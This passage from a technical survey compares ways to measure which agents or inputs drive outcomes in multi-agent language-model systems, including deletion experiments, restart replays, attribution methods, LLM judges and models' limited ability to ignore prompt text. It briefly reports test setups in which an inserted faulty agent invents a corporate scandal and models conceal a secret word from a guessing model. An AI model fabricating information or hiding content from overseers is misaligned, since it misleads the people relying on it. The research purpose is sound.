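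A developer can also delete an agent's description and keep its message. To test the effect of such descriptions, Batra and colleagues attributed the same message to a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds in favour of the message by 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Changing the source from a member of the public to a professor multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

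In deletion experiments, part of an agent's measured effect may come from how the agent is introduced. If a system prompt presents one agent as the group's most reliable member, removing that agent's messages also removes the benefit of the introduction. Giving the same introduction to a different agent would show how much of the effect transfers to that agent.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

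Much of the cost of repeating the last step comes from the new replies, because output is expensive. Asking for an answer without reasoning after the deletion could save most of that money. In the cost example, this would reduce the price with caching from 7.5 cents to about 3 cents if David's reply came last among the first answers.

Batra and colleagues' data show how much this would miss. They took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, cut off all the reasoning it had written, added the opening of the answer line and checked which option the model now found most likely. In Qwen, this matched the answer the agent eventually gave in 65.4% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22.3% of those made while reflecting alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% in Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% in Gemma. When an agent had kept its answer, the immediate answer matched in at least 97%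 of cases. (They left out questions with numeric answers because the method needs a fixed set of options.)

Many agents in a debate had therefore in effect settled on their new answer before writing any reasoning for it. The large gap between debate and reflection is partly to be expected, because an agent reflecting alone has read nothing new. Its immediate answer will usually be its old one, and it needs further reasoning to reach a different one.

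Two controls on Qwen support this reading. Replacing the deleted reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left the rates at 62.9% and 15.6%, so the number of tokens before the answer hardly matters. Replacing it instead with reasoning about an unrelated question almost closed the gap, with rates of 52.6% and 48.0%. About two thirds of that narrowing came from the rise in the reflection rate. Perhaps the unrelated text made the agents less likely to keep their previous answers.

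An immediate answer would therefore have missed about a third of the changes in Qwen and about half in the other two models. It may be good enough for choosing which deletions to test with a full repetition, but it is a poor substitute for the full repetition, especially on problems that need several steps of calculation.

### Late deletions in long debates

The more rounds a debate has had, the less a deletion at the last step can reveal. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question, three agents are worth

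$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent ones. Where the agents had disagreed at first, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents reflecting alone.

Because the remaining messages repeat so much of what each agent said, deleting one agent's messages will usually have a measured effect close to zero, whichever agent is chosen. This can happen even if one agent persuaded all the others in the second round.

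This matters most when the group is wrong. After three rounds, debate was about one point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear difference for Llama. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. To find where a shared mistake came from, an auditor has to restart the debate well before its last step.

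### Restarting from an earlier message

In the three-round example, the developer can delete David's messages and restart either before the third replies, using 6,900 tokens, or before the second replies, using 11,100. The second option is the same as exact removal with the first answers reused. Restarting earlier leaves fewer echoes, so deletion and exact removal are two ends of the same scale.

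C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, restarts a run from any single message. It returns the group to the state just before that message and has the same agent write several alternatives from the same prompt. It puts each alternative in the message's place and lets the later agents finish the run, usually several times. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average score of the runs that continue from alternative $j$, its credit is

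$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-b_{-j},$$

where $b_{-j}$ is the average score of the runs that continue from the other alternatives.

Suppose a planner writes four alternative plans, and the later agents finish the task four times from each. The plans succeed in 3, 1, 2 and 2 of their four runs. The first plan scores 0.75 and the others average 0.42, so its credit is 0.33. For $n$ alternatives with $c$ runs each, the variance due to the randomness of the runs is

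$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c\,(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run's score. For tasks that succeed about half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the standard error in this example is 0.29, nearly as large as the credit itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 130 runs per plan.

Other papers describe the method differently. Jiang and colleagues call it "fixed-continuation replay", and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, says the alternative run is generally predicted by a language model rather than executed. In the current version of Chen and colleagues' paper, only the models and the text before the message stay fixed, and the later agents run again and write new messages. That version cites work from August 2026, months after the survey appeared, so the other descriptions may reflect an earlier draft. The difference matters because a continuation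 with fixed text would keep every echo of the message, while a new one removes those that arose after the restart.

C3's credit measures how much better a message was than others the same agent might have written, not the effect of removing it. An agent that always writes equally good messages gets zero credit for each of them, even if the group would fail without that agent. To estimate the effect of the agent's presence, one has to compare its usual messages with an empty one.

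Chen and colleagues also made this comparison in the 150-question maths test described above. They call the difference the bias of ablation because they want to estimate the value of the message, but it is the quantity to measure for anyone who wants a removal effect. On the 52 questions where the first agent's message most affected both the later answers and the score, the group's average success rate was only 0.02 higher with the message than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On individual questions, the two rates differed by 0.20 on average, with the rate higher with the message on some questions and lower on others. Part of this variation is due to chance, because each question had only 16 runs with the message. An overall difference so close to zero gives little evidence that the first agent helped overall.

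The accuracy of such replays in ranking messages depends strongly on the group. In a chain of two agents running on Qwen3-4B, C3 with four runs per alternative had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen fresh runs. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve.

Rankings were much less repeatable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four runs into two halves and ranked the alternatives by each half. For the chain's opening message, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Noise roughly doubled between the shortest and the longest chain, but the real differences between alternatives shrank by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its alternative messages differ little. When two agents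 took two turns each, the correlation was 0.46, so the number of steps isn't the only factor.

A restart is accurate only if the saved record contains everything the later agents depend on, including tool results, stored memories and the decisions about who speaks next. If an agent has sent an email or changed a database, restoring the conversation doesn't undo it, so the repeated run starts with that action already taken. This applies equally when only the last step is repeated.

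### Deleting documents and other inputs

Echoes are rarely a problem with documents. If a model receives ten documents and writes one answer, deleting the third doesn't change the other nine. But if the model uses one document to decide what to search for next, deleting it can change which documents the model finds later. The main difficulty is the number of deletions, since a developer may want a score for every sentence.

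Liu and colleagues score source $s_i$ in a context $C$ by

$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $R$ the response the model has already given. A positive score means that the source made the response more likely, so the sign is the opposite of a removal effect. The model only has to evaluate an existing text, which is much quicker than writing a new one. In return, the score doesn't show what the model would have answered instead. If a deletion lowers the probability of the response from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 1.1, but the model might now give a different answer or the same answer in other words.

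Exact scores need one pass through the model for every source. AttriBoT approximates them with three savings that a developer can combine.

The first is caching. When the system deletes the tenth of forty sentences, it can reuse its stored results for the first nine. On average, this avoids about half the computation. In practice, caching made the calculation 1.6 times faster and left the scores almost unchanged.

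The second is to delete groups first. Given ten paragraphs of four sentences each, AttriBoT deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores, and then deletes each sentence in those two in turn. The number of sentences the model has to read falls from $40\times39=1{,}560$ to $10\times36+8\times7=416$, a factor of 3.75. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

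The third is to score the sources with a smaller model. The large model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family estimates how likely that response is with and without each source. Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the large model. Its sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.88 with those from the 1-billion-parameter version. The smaller model can also select sentences for the large one to check. Ten sentences selected by the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of those that scored unusually high with the large model.

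With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, the three savings multiply to a theoretical speed-up of about $1.6\times3.75\times70=420$ times. Liu and colleagues report measured speed-ups of more than 300 times. At that speed, scoring all the sources took a thirtieth of the time needed to write the response.

Accuracy was measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the approximation ranks the large model's most influential sources near the top. For HotpotQA, the scores were also compared with sentences that people had marked as important. Against these labels, precision fell by only 10% at a 300-fold speed-up. Agreement with the large model's own scores fell more, and that is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to know what influenced the model. The experiments used models from 2024 and mostly short answers, so the proxy correlations need checking again for newer models and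 longer replies.

Repeated information is a more serious limitation. If two paragraphs state the same fact, deleting either one changes nothing, so AttriBoT may discard both in its first step. Liu and colleagues advise removing duplicates before scoring. This is sensible for documents but doesn't help with a debate, where agents keep restating each other's arguments and the repetition is part of what the developer wants to trace.

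### Deleting at random

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes many sources at once. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method draws a random set of sources to keep, measures the probability of the original response with only those sources present, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx w_0+\sum_j w_j v_j,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the response and $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ was present and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is the source's score. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which suits cases where only a few sources matter.

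ContextCite treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out. Suppose two documents contain the same fact, the model gives a certain answer only if it sees at least one of them, and ContextCite keeps each document half of the time. The model then always gives that answer when the first document is present, and gives it half of the time when the first is absent, because the second is present half of the time. If that answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, each document gets a weight of one half before the penalty, which is its Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out gives both documents zero because removing either one doesn't change the answer.

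Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with several orders of magnitude less computation. But they defined accuracy as agreement with leave-one-out, so ContextCite loses accuracy by this measure when it shares credit between duplicates. AttriBoT is better for predicting what would happen if one document were missing. Random deletion has an advantage for finding every document that supports an answer, which this test doesn't measure.

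One could treat the messages in a debate as sources too, delete random subsets of them before the last step, and fit a linear model to the resulting answers. This would reveal repeated arguments that deleting one message at a time misses. It would still not reveal which agent first made the argument, because all the messages were written with every agent present.

### What each method needs from the model

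| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Message deletion, C3 | Text replies |
| Adoption margin, immediate answer | Probabilities of the answer options, and control over how the reply begins |
| AttriBoT, ContextCite | Probability of a given response |
| Attention weights, attention blocking, gradients | The model's weights and internal values |

Gradient methods replace the deletions with a single calculation of how sensitive the probability of the response is to tiny changes in each source's numerical representation. This is fast, but sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting a whole paragraph. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Llama, AttriBoT gave a better combination of speed and accuracy than gradients, attention weights or a simple measure of each source's similarity to the response. With Qwen 2.5 72B, attention weights were surprisingly competitive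 with AttriBoT for the same amount of compute.

If a service returns only text, a developer can apply only the first row to the model itself. As a partial workaround, the developer can have an open model act as a proxy and score the returned text with and without each source. Liu and colleagues tried proxies from a different model family and found that accuracy fell somewhat but the method still worked. These scores measure how each deletion affects the proxy, so the developer should confirm the highest-ranked sources by deleting them and asking the real model again.

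## Asking another model to predict the result of a removal

In judge prediction, a separate model, the judge, reads the record of a finished run and predicts whether the group would have succeeded without certain agents. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with the real results of every coalition.

### What the judge reads and returns

Lu and colleagues' prompt describes the judge as a "counterfactual evaluator for a multi-agent system". It contains the task, the orchestrator's messages and each worker's messages, with every transcript labeled as active or ablated (removed). It then lists the agents to disregard and gives the question "Counterfactually, would the task succeed using only the active agents?" The judge returns a 1 or a 0, with its reasoning.

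The ablated agents' messages stay in the prompt, so the judge has to ignore text it has just read. The active agents' messages may also repeat content from the ablated agents. In the earlier example, C's argument for 52 reached B through A. A judge that looks for the right answer in A's and B's transcripts will find it there and may predict success, although the re-run without C ended at 48.

The template has no separate place for the correct answer, the full group's actual result, or the rule the group follows when an agent is missing. The judge therefore has to work out both whether an answer is right and whether the smaller group would have reached it.

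To estimate David's removal effect on 100 tasks, the developer asks the judge to predict the result of each task with David ablated and takes the share of 1s as the reduced group's score. The judge also has to predict the full group's results, which brings leave-one-out to $n+1$ predictions per task. Using the full group's real score instead would add the judge's bias to the estimate. Suppose the group really scores 60 with David and 55 without him, and the judge overestimates every group by 20 points. The predicted scores are 80 and 75, and their difference of −5 is correct. Subtracting the real 60 from the predicted 75 gives +15, which makes a useful agent look harmful.

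### Predictions against real runs

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 as judges. GPT-5-mini did best on PlanCraft, the crafting benchmark. The table gives its agreement with exact removal across all coalitions, as $R^2$ and then Spearman's rank correlation.

| Layout | PlanCraft | WorkBench | BrowseComp-Plus | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 / 0.47 | −2.54 / 0.93 | −2169 / −0.74 | 0.96 / 0.76 |
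| Decentralised | 0.78 / 0.72 | −1.10 / 0.84 | 0.22 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.77 |
| Centralised | −15.61 / 0.74 | −0.38 / 0.81 | −1.20 / 0.36 | −0.79 / 0.84 |
| Hybrid | −2.16 / −0.08 | −0.32 / 0.61 | −1.04 / −0.27 | −0.26 / 0.80 |

Eleven of the sixteen $R^2$ values are negative, but the rank correlations are much better. On PlanCraft, the judge's rank correlation is 0.72 in the decentralised layout and 0.74 in the centralised one, not far below the 0.76 to 0.86 between two exact re-runs.

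The judges mostly erred by predicting success where the smaller group failed. On individual PlanCraft tasks, their predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. In the centralised and hybrid layouts, the average coalition solved only 11% to 15% of the tasks, so always predicting failure would have been wrong only that often.

Using a larger model as the judge didn't help. On centralised PlanCraft, GPT-5.4 had an $R^2$ of −39.48 and a rank correlation of 0.67, both worse than GPT-5-mini's. In the independent layout, its $R^2$ was −17.90, against 0.38 for GPT-5-mini. It overestimated success more, perhaps because a more capable model can generate more ways the remaining agents might have solved the task. The stronger models OpenAI has since released may do better, though this comparison gives no reason to expect it.

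### Why the order can survive

Suppose the judge predicts success for a share $a$ of the tasks that a coalition would really solve, and for a share $f$ of the tasks that it would really fail. If the coalition's real score is $s$, its predicted score is

$$\hat s = a s + f(1-s) = f + (a-f)\,s .$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $f$ and both stay the same for every coalition, a coalition with a higher real score always gets a higher prediction. With $a=0.9$ and $f=0.5$, three coalitions with real scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 get predictions of 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62. These predictions rank the coalitions perfectly, but they are so far from the real scores that $R^2$ is −21.

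The predicted effect of a removal is the difference between two predictions. Subtracting them cancels the constant $f$ but leaves the factor $a-f$, so a real difference of 10 points becomes a predicted difference of 4. A developer could use such estimates to choose which agent to drop, but not to decide whether an agent is worth its cost.

Lu and colleagues found that the judge generally predicted larger effects than exact removal showed, with a median absolute Shapley value of 0.048 compared with 0.026. Constant error rates could only have made the predicted effects smaller than the real ones. Noise may explain part of the gap, but it was largest for orchestrators, which suggests that the error rates depend on which agent is missing. In the centralised BrowseComp-Plus group, the judge assigned nearly all the importance to one agent, while the real effects were much more evenly spread (the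 Shapley values had an entropy of 0.155 for the judge and 0.629 for exact removal).

### The best case and the worst

All four judges predicted the real scores most accurately on LiveCodeBench in the independent layout, with $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.96. They predicted scores of 0.00 to 0.10 for the coalitions without the Coder, which actually score zero, and 0.6 to 0.8 for the others.

The judges' predictions had rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87 with the real scores. A rule that ignored the transcripts and checked only whether the Coder was present would have reached at least 0.91, since seven of the 15 coalitions lack the Coder. The judges correctly predicted that a group without a program fails, but their predictions gave no reliable information about the other three agents.

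Even this ability weakened once the agents could communicate. The judges then gave much higher scores to coalitions without the Coder, and $R^2$ fell to 0.50 at best in the centralised and decentralised layouts. This is probably because the agents in these layouts share one copy of the program. When the Reviewer opens it, the Coder's work appears in the Reviewer's transcript, so a judge that ignores only the Coder's own messages still sees a finished solution. In the independent layout, each agent has its own copy, so the Coder's work appears only in the Coder's transcript.

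The four judges did worst on BrowseComp-Plus, where their rank correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77. This layout is also independent, so echoes can't explain the result. The full group solved only 4% of these research questions, while the judges predicted scores between 0.2 and 0.5. The judge calls averaged about 7,600 tokens per question, including the reply, but each real run used over 300,000, much of it repeated history. The judges can't have read many of the documents the agents found, so they had little to judge by except how convincing an answer looked.

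The negative correlations mean less than the overestimates. The $R^2$ values imply that the coalitions' real scores had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, so their "true" order depended on differences of about one question in a hundred. The four negative results are also not independent, because all the judges' predictions were compared with the same few real scores.

### More elaborate judging

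Lu and colleagues tried three standard ways of improving a judge, using GPT-5-mini on PlanCraft. The first gave the judge a rubric for counterfactual reasoning and asked it to reason step by step. The second, self-refinement, had the judge criticise and revise that judgement. The third, self-consistency, took a majority vote over three slightly varied versions of the original judgement, at three times the cost.

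| Judge | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.78 / 0.72 | −15.61 / 0.74 | −2.16 / −0.08 |
| Rubric | −2.28 / 0.46 | −52.03 / 0.61 | −33.03 / 0.63 |
| Self-refinement | −1.15 / 0.46 | −43.58 / 0.61 | −29.19 / 0.63 |
| Self-consistency | 0.34 / 0.57 | −22.17 / 0.77 | −17.12 / 0.65 |

All three made $R^2$ worse in these layouts. In the centralised and hybrid groups, the average coalition's real score was 0.11 to 0.15, and they overestimated it by 0.43 to 0.47. To overestimate by that much, they must have predicted success for about half of the real failures, even if they recognised every real success.

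The hybrid rankings did improve, from −0.08 to more than 0.6. Self-consistency improved them too, like the other two, which is odd because a vote over three near-copies of a judgement should mostly agree with the original. The original prompt's result in the hybrid layout may therefore be unusually bad for some reason unrelated to the judge's ability, and the improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

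### Leave-one-out decisions

These comparisons cover every coalition, including many that are missing most of the agents. Leave-one-out uses only seven of the 63 coalitions in a group of six. A judge might be more accurate about small changes than large ones, but the baseline of predicting no change is also much harder to beat when only one agent leaves.

To test the practical consequence, Lu and colleagues ranked agents by leave-one-out, removed the one whose removal looked most beneficial, and ran the smaller group on 200 new tasks. Success rose or stayed the same in 12 of 16 combinations of benchmark and layout when the ranking came from exact removal, but fell in 11 of 16 when it came from the judge's predictions. In a repeat with other models as agents and GPT-5-mini as the judge, the two methods generally removed agents in a similar order, so using a judge doesn't inevitably lead to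 poor removals.

Lu and colleagues call judge prediction "introspective removal" and present it as a form of IntrospecLOO, the method from Cui and colleagues. In IntrospecLOO, however, the debaters themselves answer again, and the developer marks their answers against the correct ones. A wrong answer counts as wrong however convincing it is, so the judges' main error, predicting success for groups that fail, can't arise in the same way. Both methods still have the problem of echoes, and both require a model to disregard text that is still in the prompt. The judges' results are therefore a reason for caution about IntrospecLOO, but they don't measure its accuracy.

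### Fewer tokens and cheaper tokens

For one leave-one-out run on 100 tasks in all four layouts, the judge used far fewer tokens than exact removal, and each token cost much less.

| Benchmark | Exact removal | Judge | Fewer tokens | Cheaper tokens | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 80.9M, $213 | 10.8M, $3.24 | 7.5× | 8.8× | 66× |
| WorkBench | 22.5M, $44 | 4.9M, $2.03 | 4.6× | 4.7× | 22× |
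| BrowseComp-Plus | 709.8M, $1,857 | 16.7M, $4.66 | 42.5× | 9.4× | 399× |
| LiveCodeBench | 165.1M, $625 | 16.1M, $5.15 | 10.3× | 11.8× | 121× |

Predicting the result instead of running the group saves tokens, especially on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agents search and read documents over many steps and the judge reads a comparatively short record once. The lower price per token has two other causes. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, while the judge's average price of about 30 cents per million tokens on PlanCraft suggests a much smaller model, probably GPT-5-mini. Most of a judge's tokens are also input, which costs less than output. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the developer would lose much of the price advantage and, on the evidence above, gain no accuracy.

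The figures for exact removal include the original run, but the judge's figures don't, even though the judge needs that run's transcripts. This makes no difference to a developer who already has the logs. For one who doesn't, counting the original run reduces the saving in tokens to about 3.5 times on PlanCraft and 5 times on BrowseComp-Plus. With that run counted, the saving can never exceed $n+1$ times, however few tokens the judge uses.

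*Agent That Matters*, a workshop version of the same project, found instead that introspective removal significantly increased token use in MetaGPT, the simulated software company, and failed to match exact removal. The abstract gives neither a figure nor a reason, but it calls the procedure "in-context ablation", which suggests that the agents kept running with an instruction to ignore another agent. If so, every agent still produced output and read some extra text, whereas actually removing an agent saves the tokens it would have used. The tasks may also have contributed, because MetaGPT wrote short programs for two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and avoiding a repeat of a short run saves fewer tokens.

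### Naming the agent that caused a failure

Developers more often give a judge the log of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible, and at which step. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting that one action would have made the run succeed.

Who&When compares an agent with a version of itself that acted correctly, which differs from measuring the effect of removing it. If a Coder agent makes a fatal mistake, it caused the failure, but removing it leaves no program at all. Results on Who&When therefore don't measure the accuracy of predicted removals, but they do show how well a model can work out a counterfactual from a log. In the original tests, the best models identified the step that caused the failure less than 10% of the time.

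Naming the agent is easier, but a single judge can still do no better than chance. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, gave 121 of the benchmark's failures to three models, each reading the whole log in one call. Their accuracy was 30.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 40.5% for GPT-OSS 120B and 36.4% for GPT-OSS 20B. These groups have only two to four agents, so picking one at random would be right about 36% of the time. (The judges could also accuse several components or none, and only an exact match counted, which makes their task harder than a forced choice.)

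POIROT replaces the outside judge with the agents that did the work. A separate model first lists every component where a failure could start, including tools and people. Each agent then writes a private report on its own conduct and that of the other agents. In the full version, the agents read one another's reports and question each other before they vote in private. The method adds up the votes, giving slightly more weight to an agent that accuses itself, and names the components with the highest totals. On Who&When, the full version was right in 57.9%, 53.7% and 50.4% of the cases for the same three models.

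Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also built two test systems with inserted faults, so the faulty agent is known without relying on annotators' opinions. One simulates a rehabilitation clinic. The other is a trading group of twelve agents, in which one agent might, for example, invent a corporate scandal. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the trading group, by what each agent had seen before voting.

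| Model | Single judge | Log only | Log and own report | All reports | After questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

The agents did best when they voted without reading each other's reports. With DeepSeek, reading the reports raised the share of unanimous votes from 0% to 55% and cut accuracy by 49 points. The trading data contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated later than the simulated day, and most reports mentioned it. After reading about it, many agents added the Fundamentals Analyst, which handles those data, to their list of suspects. They still named the agent that was actually at fault, but the analyst now received as many votes. When the agents then questioned one another, they recovered only part of the lost accuracy with the first two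 models and none of it with the third.

The single judge had a similar weakness. It wrongly named the Fundamentals Analyst in 36 to 68 of the 85 trials where another agent was at fault. With GPT-OSS 120B, it returned nearly the same answer in all 17 trials of each fault, which suggests that it had fallen back on a default answer to a very long log.

The comparison between POIROT and the single judge favours POIROT in one respect, because POIROT names exactly as many components as there were real culprits, a number that nobody knows in practice. A single judge that names the culprit and one innocent agent scores zero, while a group of agents that all make this mistake can still be right together if they name different innocent agents. With DeepSeek on the trading group, in the full version, each agent's own votes were exactly right at most 8% of the time, and the combined answer was right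 67% of the time. Some of that gain comes from pooling the agents' views, and some from knowing how many names to keep. A fair test would also tell the single judge how many culprits there were.

### Testing the guess by running it

The annotators' labels on Who&When are themselves uncertain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of its cases and doubted the label in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, an orchestrator had given a bad instruction and a worker had carried it out badly, so blaming either one alone made little sense. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

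GPT-5 found the marked step in 53% of the cases with clear labels and 7% of those with doubtful labels. GPT-4o found it in 44% and 24%. The samples are small. Ma and colleagues also noticed the doubtful labels while comparing them with models' answers, so a case may have been more likely to count as doubtful when those answers differed from its label. Even so, a judge that is right in about half of the clear cases is a weak basis for blaming an agent.

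DoVer treats the judge's answer as a guess and tests it. It splits a failed run into attempts. For each attempt, a model names a faulty step and writes a correction, either a clearer instruction to a worker or a changed plan. The system then restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue, and it does this three times. DoVer counts the guess as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs but made no real progress. An intermediate category covers corrections that brought the group closer to a solution without reaching it, and everything else is inconclusive.

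Ma and colleagues used re-runs to test 234 guesses by a GPT-4o judge in Magentic-One, a group in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The re-runs validated 49 guesses, refuted 46, partly validated 16 and were inconclusive for 123. About half of the 95 guesses that were either validated or refuted were therefore right, which a developer could not have learned from the judge's explanations alone.

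One refuted guess was about a question on train timetables. The model attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Following the correction, the agent opened the file again, and the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, the correction required the same agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases.

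A successful re-run doesn't prove that the guess was right, because a failed task may succeed by chance on another attempt, and a clearer instruction can help even if the original one did no harm. Restarting from the same point without the correction would show how many of the successes come from trying again. The overall success rate after a correction was 18% on the harder web tasks and 28% on the easier ones, so even a modest rate of success by chance would account for a large part of it.

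## How reliable models are about their own counterfactuals

Instructed disregard depends on how well a model can answer as if it had not read part of its input. Bob has read David's messages, and the developer wants the answer Bob would give if he hadn't. Bob could answer again while ignoring the messages, predict what he would have answered without them, or explain afterwards which messages changed his answer.

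A model may be able to disregard an input when told to, predict what it would have answered without that input, or identify which input changed its answer. It could have one of these abilities without the others. Instructed disregard needs only the first, because the developer counts the agents' new answers and ignores what they say about themselves. Asking Bob whether he would have chosen option D without David relies on the second, and asking him who convinced him relies on the third. In each case, the only firm check is to change the input and run the model again.

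### Ignoring text that is still in the prompt

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) ran a test that closely resembles instructed disregard. They wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither. The ninth version shows what the model answers without that information, so it corresponds to exact removal. They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

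For each prompt, they measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows the average distance from the model's answer to the ninth version.

| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to estimate the decision without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
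| A redacted copy, and a request to forget the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from the ones it should have reproduced. In the last row, the conversation contained the full scenario and then a correctly redacted version, and the researchers asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the full one. This instruction, which is much like asking Bob to forget David, roughly doubled GPT-4.1's error compared with no instruction.

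With the redacted copy in the conversation, neither race nor gender had a detectable overall effect on either model's answers. Someone who checked only for average bias would have approved the method, although the models' answers to individual scenarios were far from the blinded ones.

A large distance doesn't always mean a different decision. If the log-odds of "yes" fall from 15 to 6, the model still answers "yes" almost every time. Some of the distance may also come from the instruction itself, since the blinded prompts didn't include it. Both models became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender, which fits that explanation. Adding the same instruction to the blinded prompts would separate its effect from the rest of the distance, much as a control round does for a debate.

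*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) uses 200 short texts that state a fact and then correct it, for example by moving a meeting from Thursday to Monday. The researchers measured how strongly a model still favoured Thursday when it completed a sentence about the meeting. They compared this with control texts that mentioned Thursday just as often, but as the day of a dinner. In eight of nine models, the odds of the old value were between 1.8 and 10 times as high after a correction as after the control text. Those odds may have been tiny to begin with, so the models could still have said Monday nearly every time. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the odds of the old value were lower after a correction.

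According to the review of earlier work in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models that grade answers also drift towards earlier scores they are shown, even when told to disregard them.

### Pushing too far the other way

A model trying to ignore some text may still be influenced by it, or may overcorrect in the opposite direction, so a developer can't rely on measuring the error and subtracting it. In one of Christian and Mazor's scenarios, about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men. When they asked it to estimate its decision without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by about three times as much.

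Creative writing shows both effects. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept never named it, but their texts were still slightly closer to it in meaning than texts written from prompts that didn't mention it. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, had them write stories, and asked a second model to guess the word. When the writers were told to actively hide the word, the guesser did worse than chance for every writer except DeepSeek, because the stories avoided the word so clearly that the avoidance was itself a clue.

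An agent that tries to disregard David might therefore keep part of his argument or turn against it. Bob seems more likely to have turned against it in the switch described earlier, from the correct 1/35 to 1/8. A developer can't tell which has happened from the new answer alone.

### When ignoring works

Models can ignore some of the material in their input. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* also cites evidence that graders given a wrong reference answer often ignore it. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a model whose training mixed addition problems with passages of Shakespeare still added well when similar passages interrupted the calculation. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the share of Shakespeare rose.

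However, Shakespeare is easy to tell apart from arithmetic, and the model had learned during training that the Shakespeare didn't matter. David's messages are about the question Bob is trying to answer and may be right, so Bob has to set aside information that would help him if he is to disregard them.

A model's confidence also seems to affect how well it can disregard an input. An anchor is a number that draws later estimates towards it, even when it is arbitrary. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which confident models could resist anchors and unsure models remained susceptible, regardless of their accuracy. If other agents' answers work like anchors, telling an agent to disregard them will be least reliable when it is unsure, which is also when another agent is most likely to have changed the answer.

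### Pretending not to know

The best evidence on whether stronger models, or models that reason at length, do better concerns facts from training instead of text in the prompt, so it bears on debates only indirectly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Some outcomes were known before any of the models finished training, and the rest became known only afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. A model that could do this should have forecast both groups about equally well.

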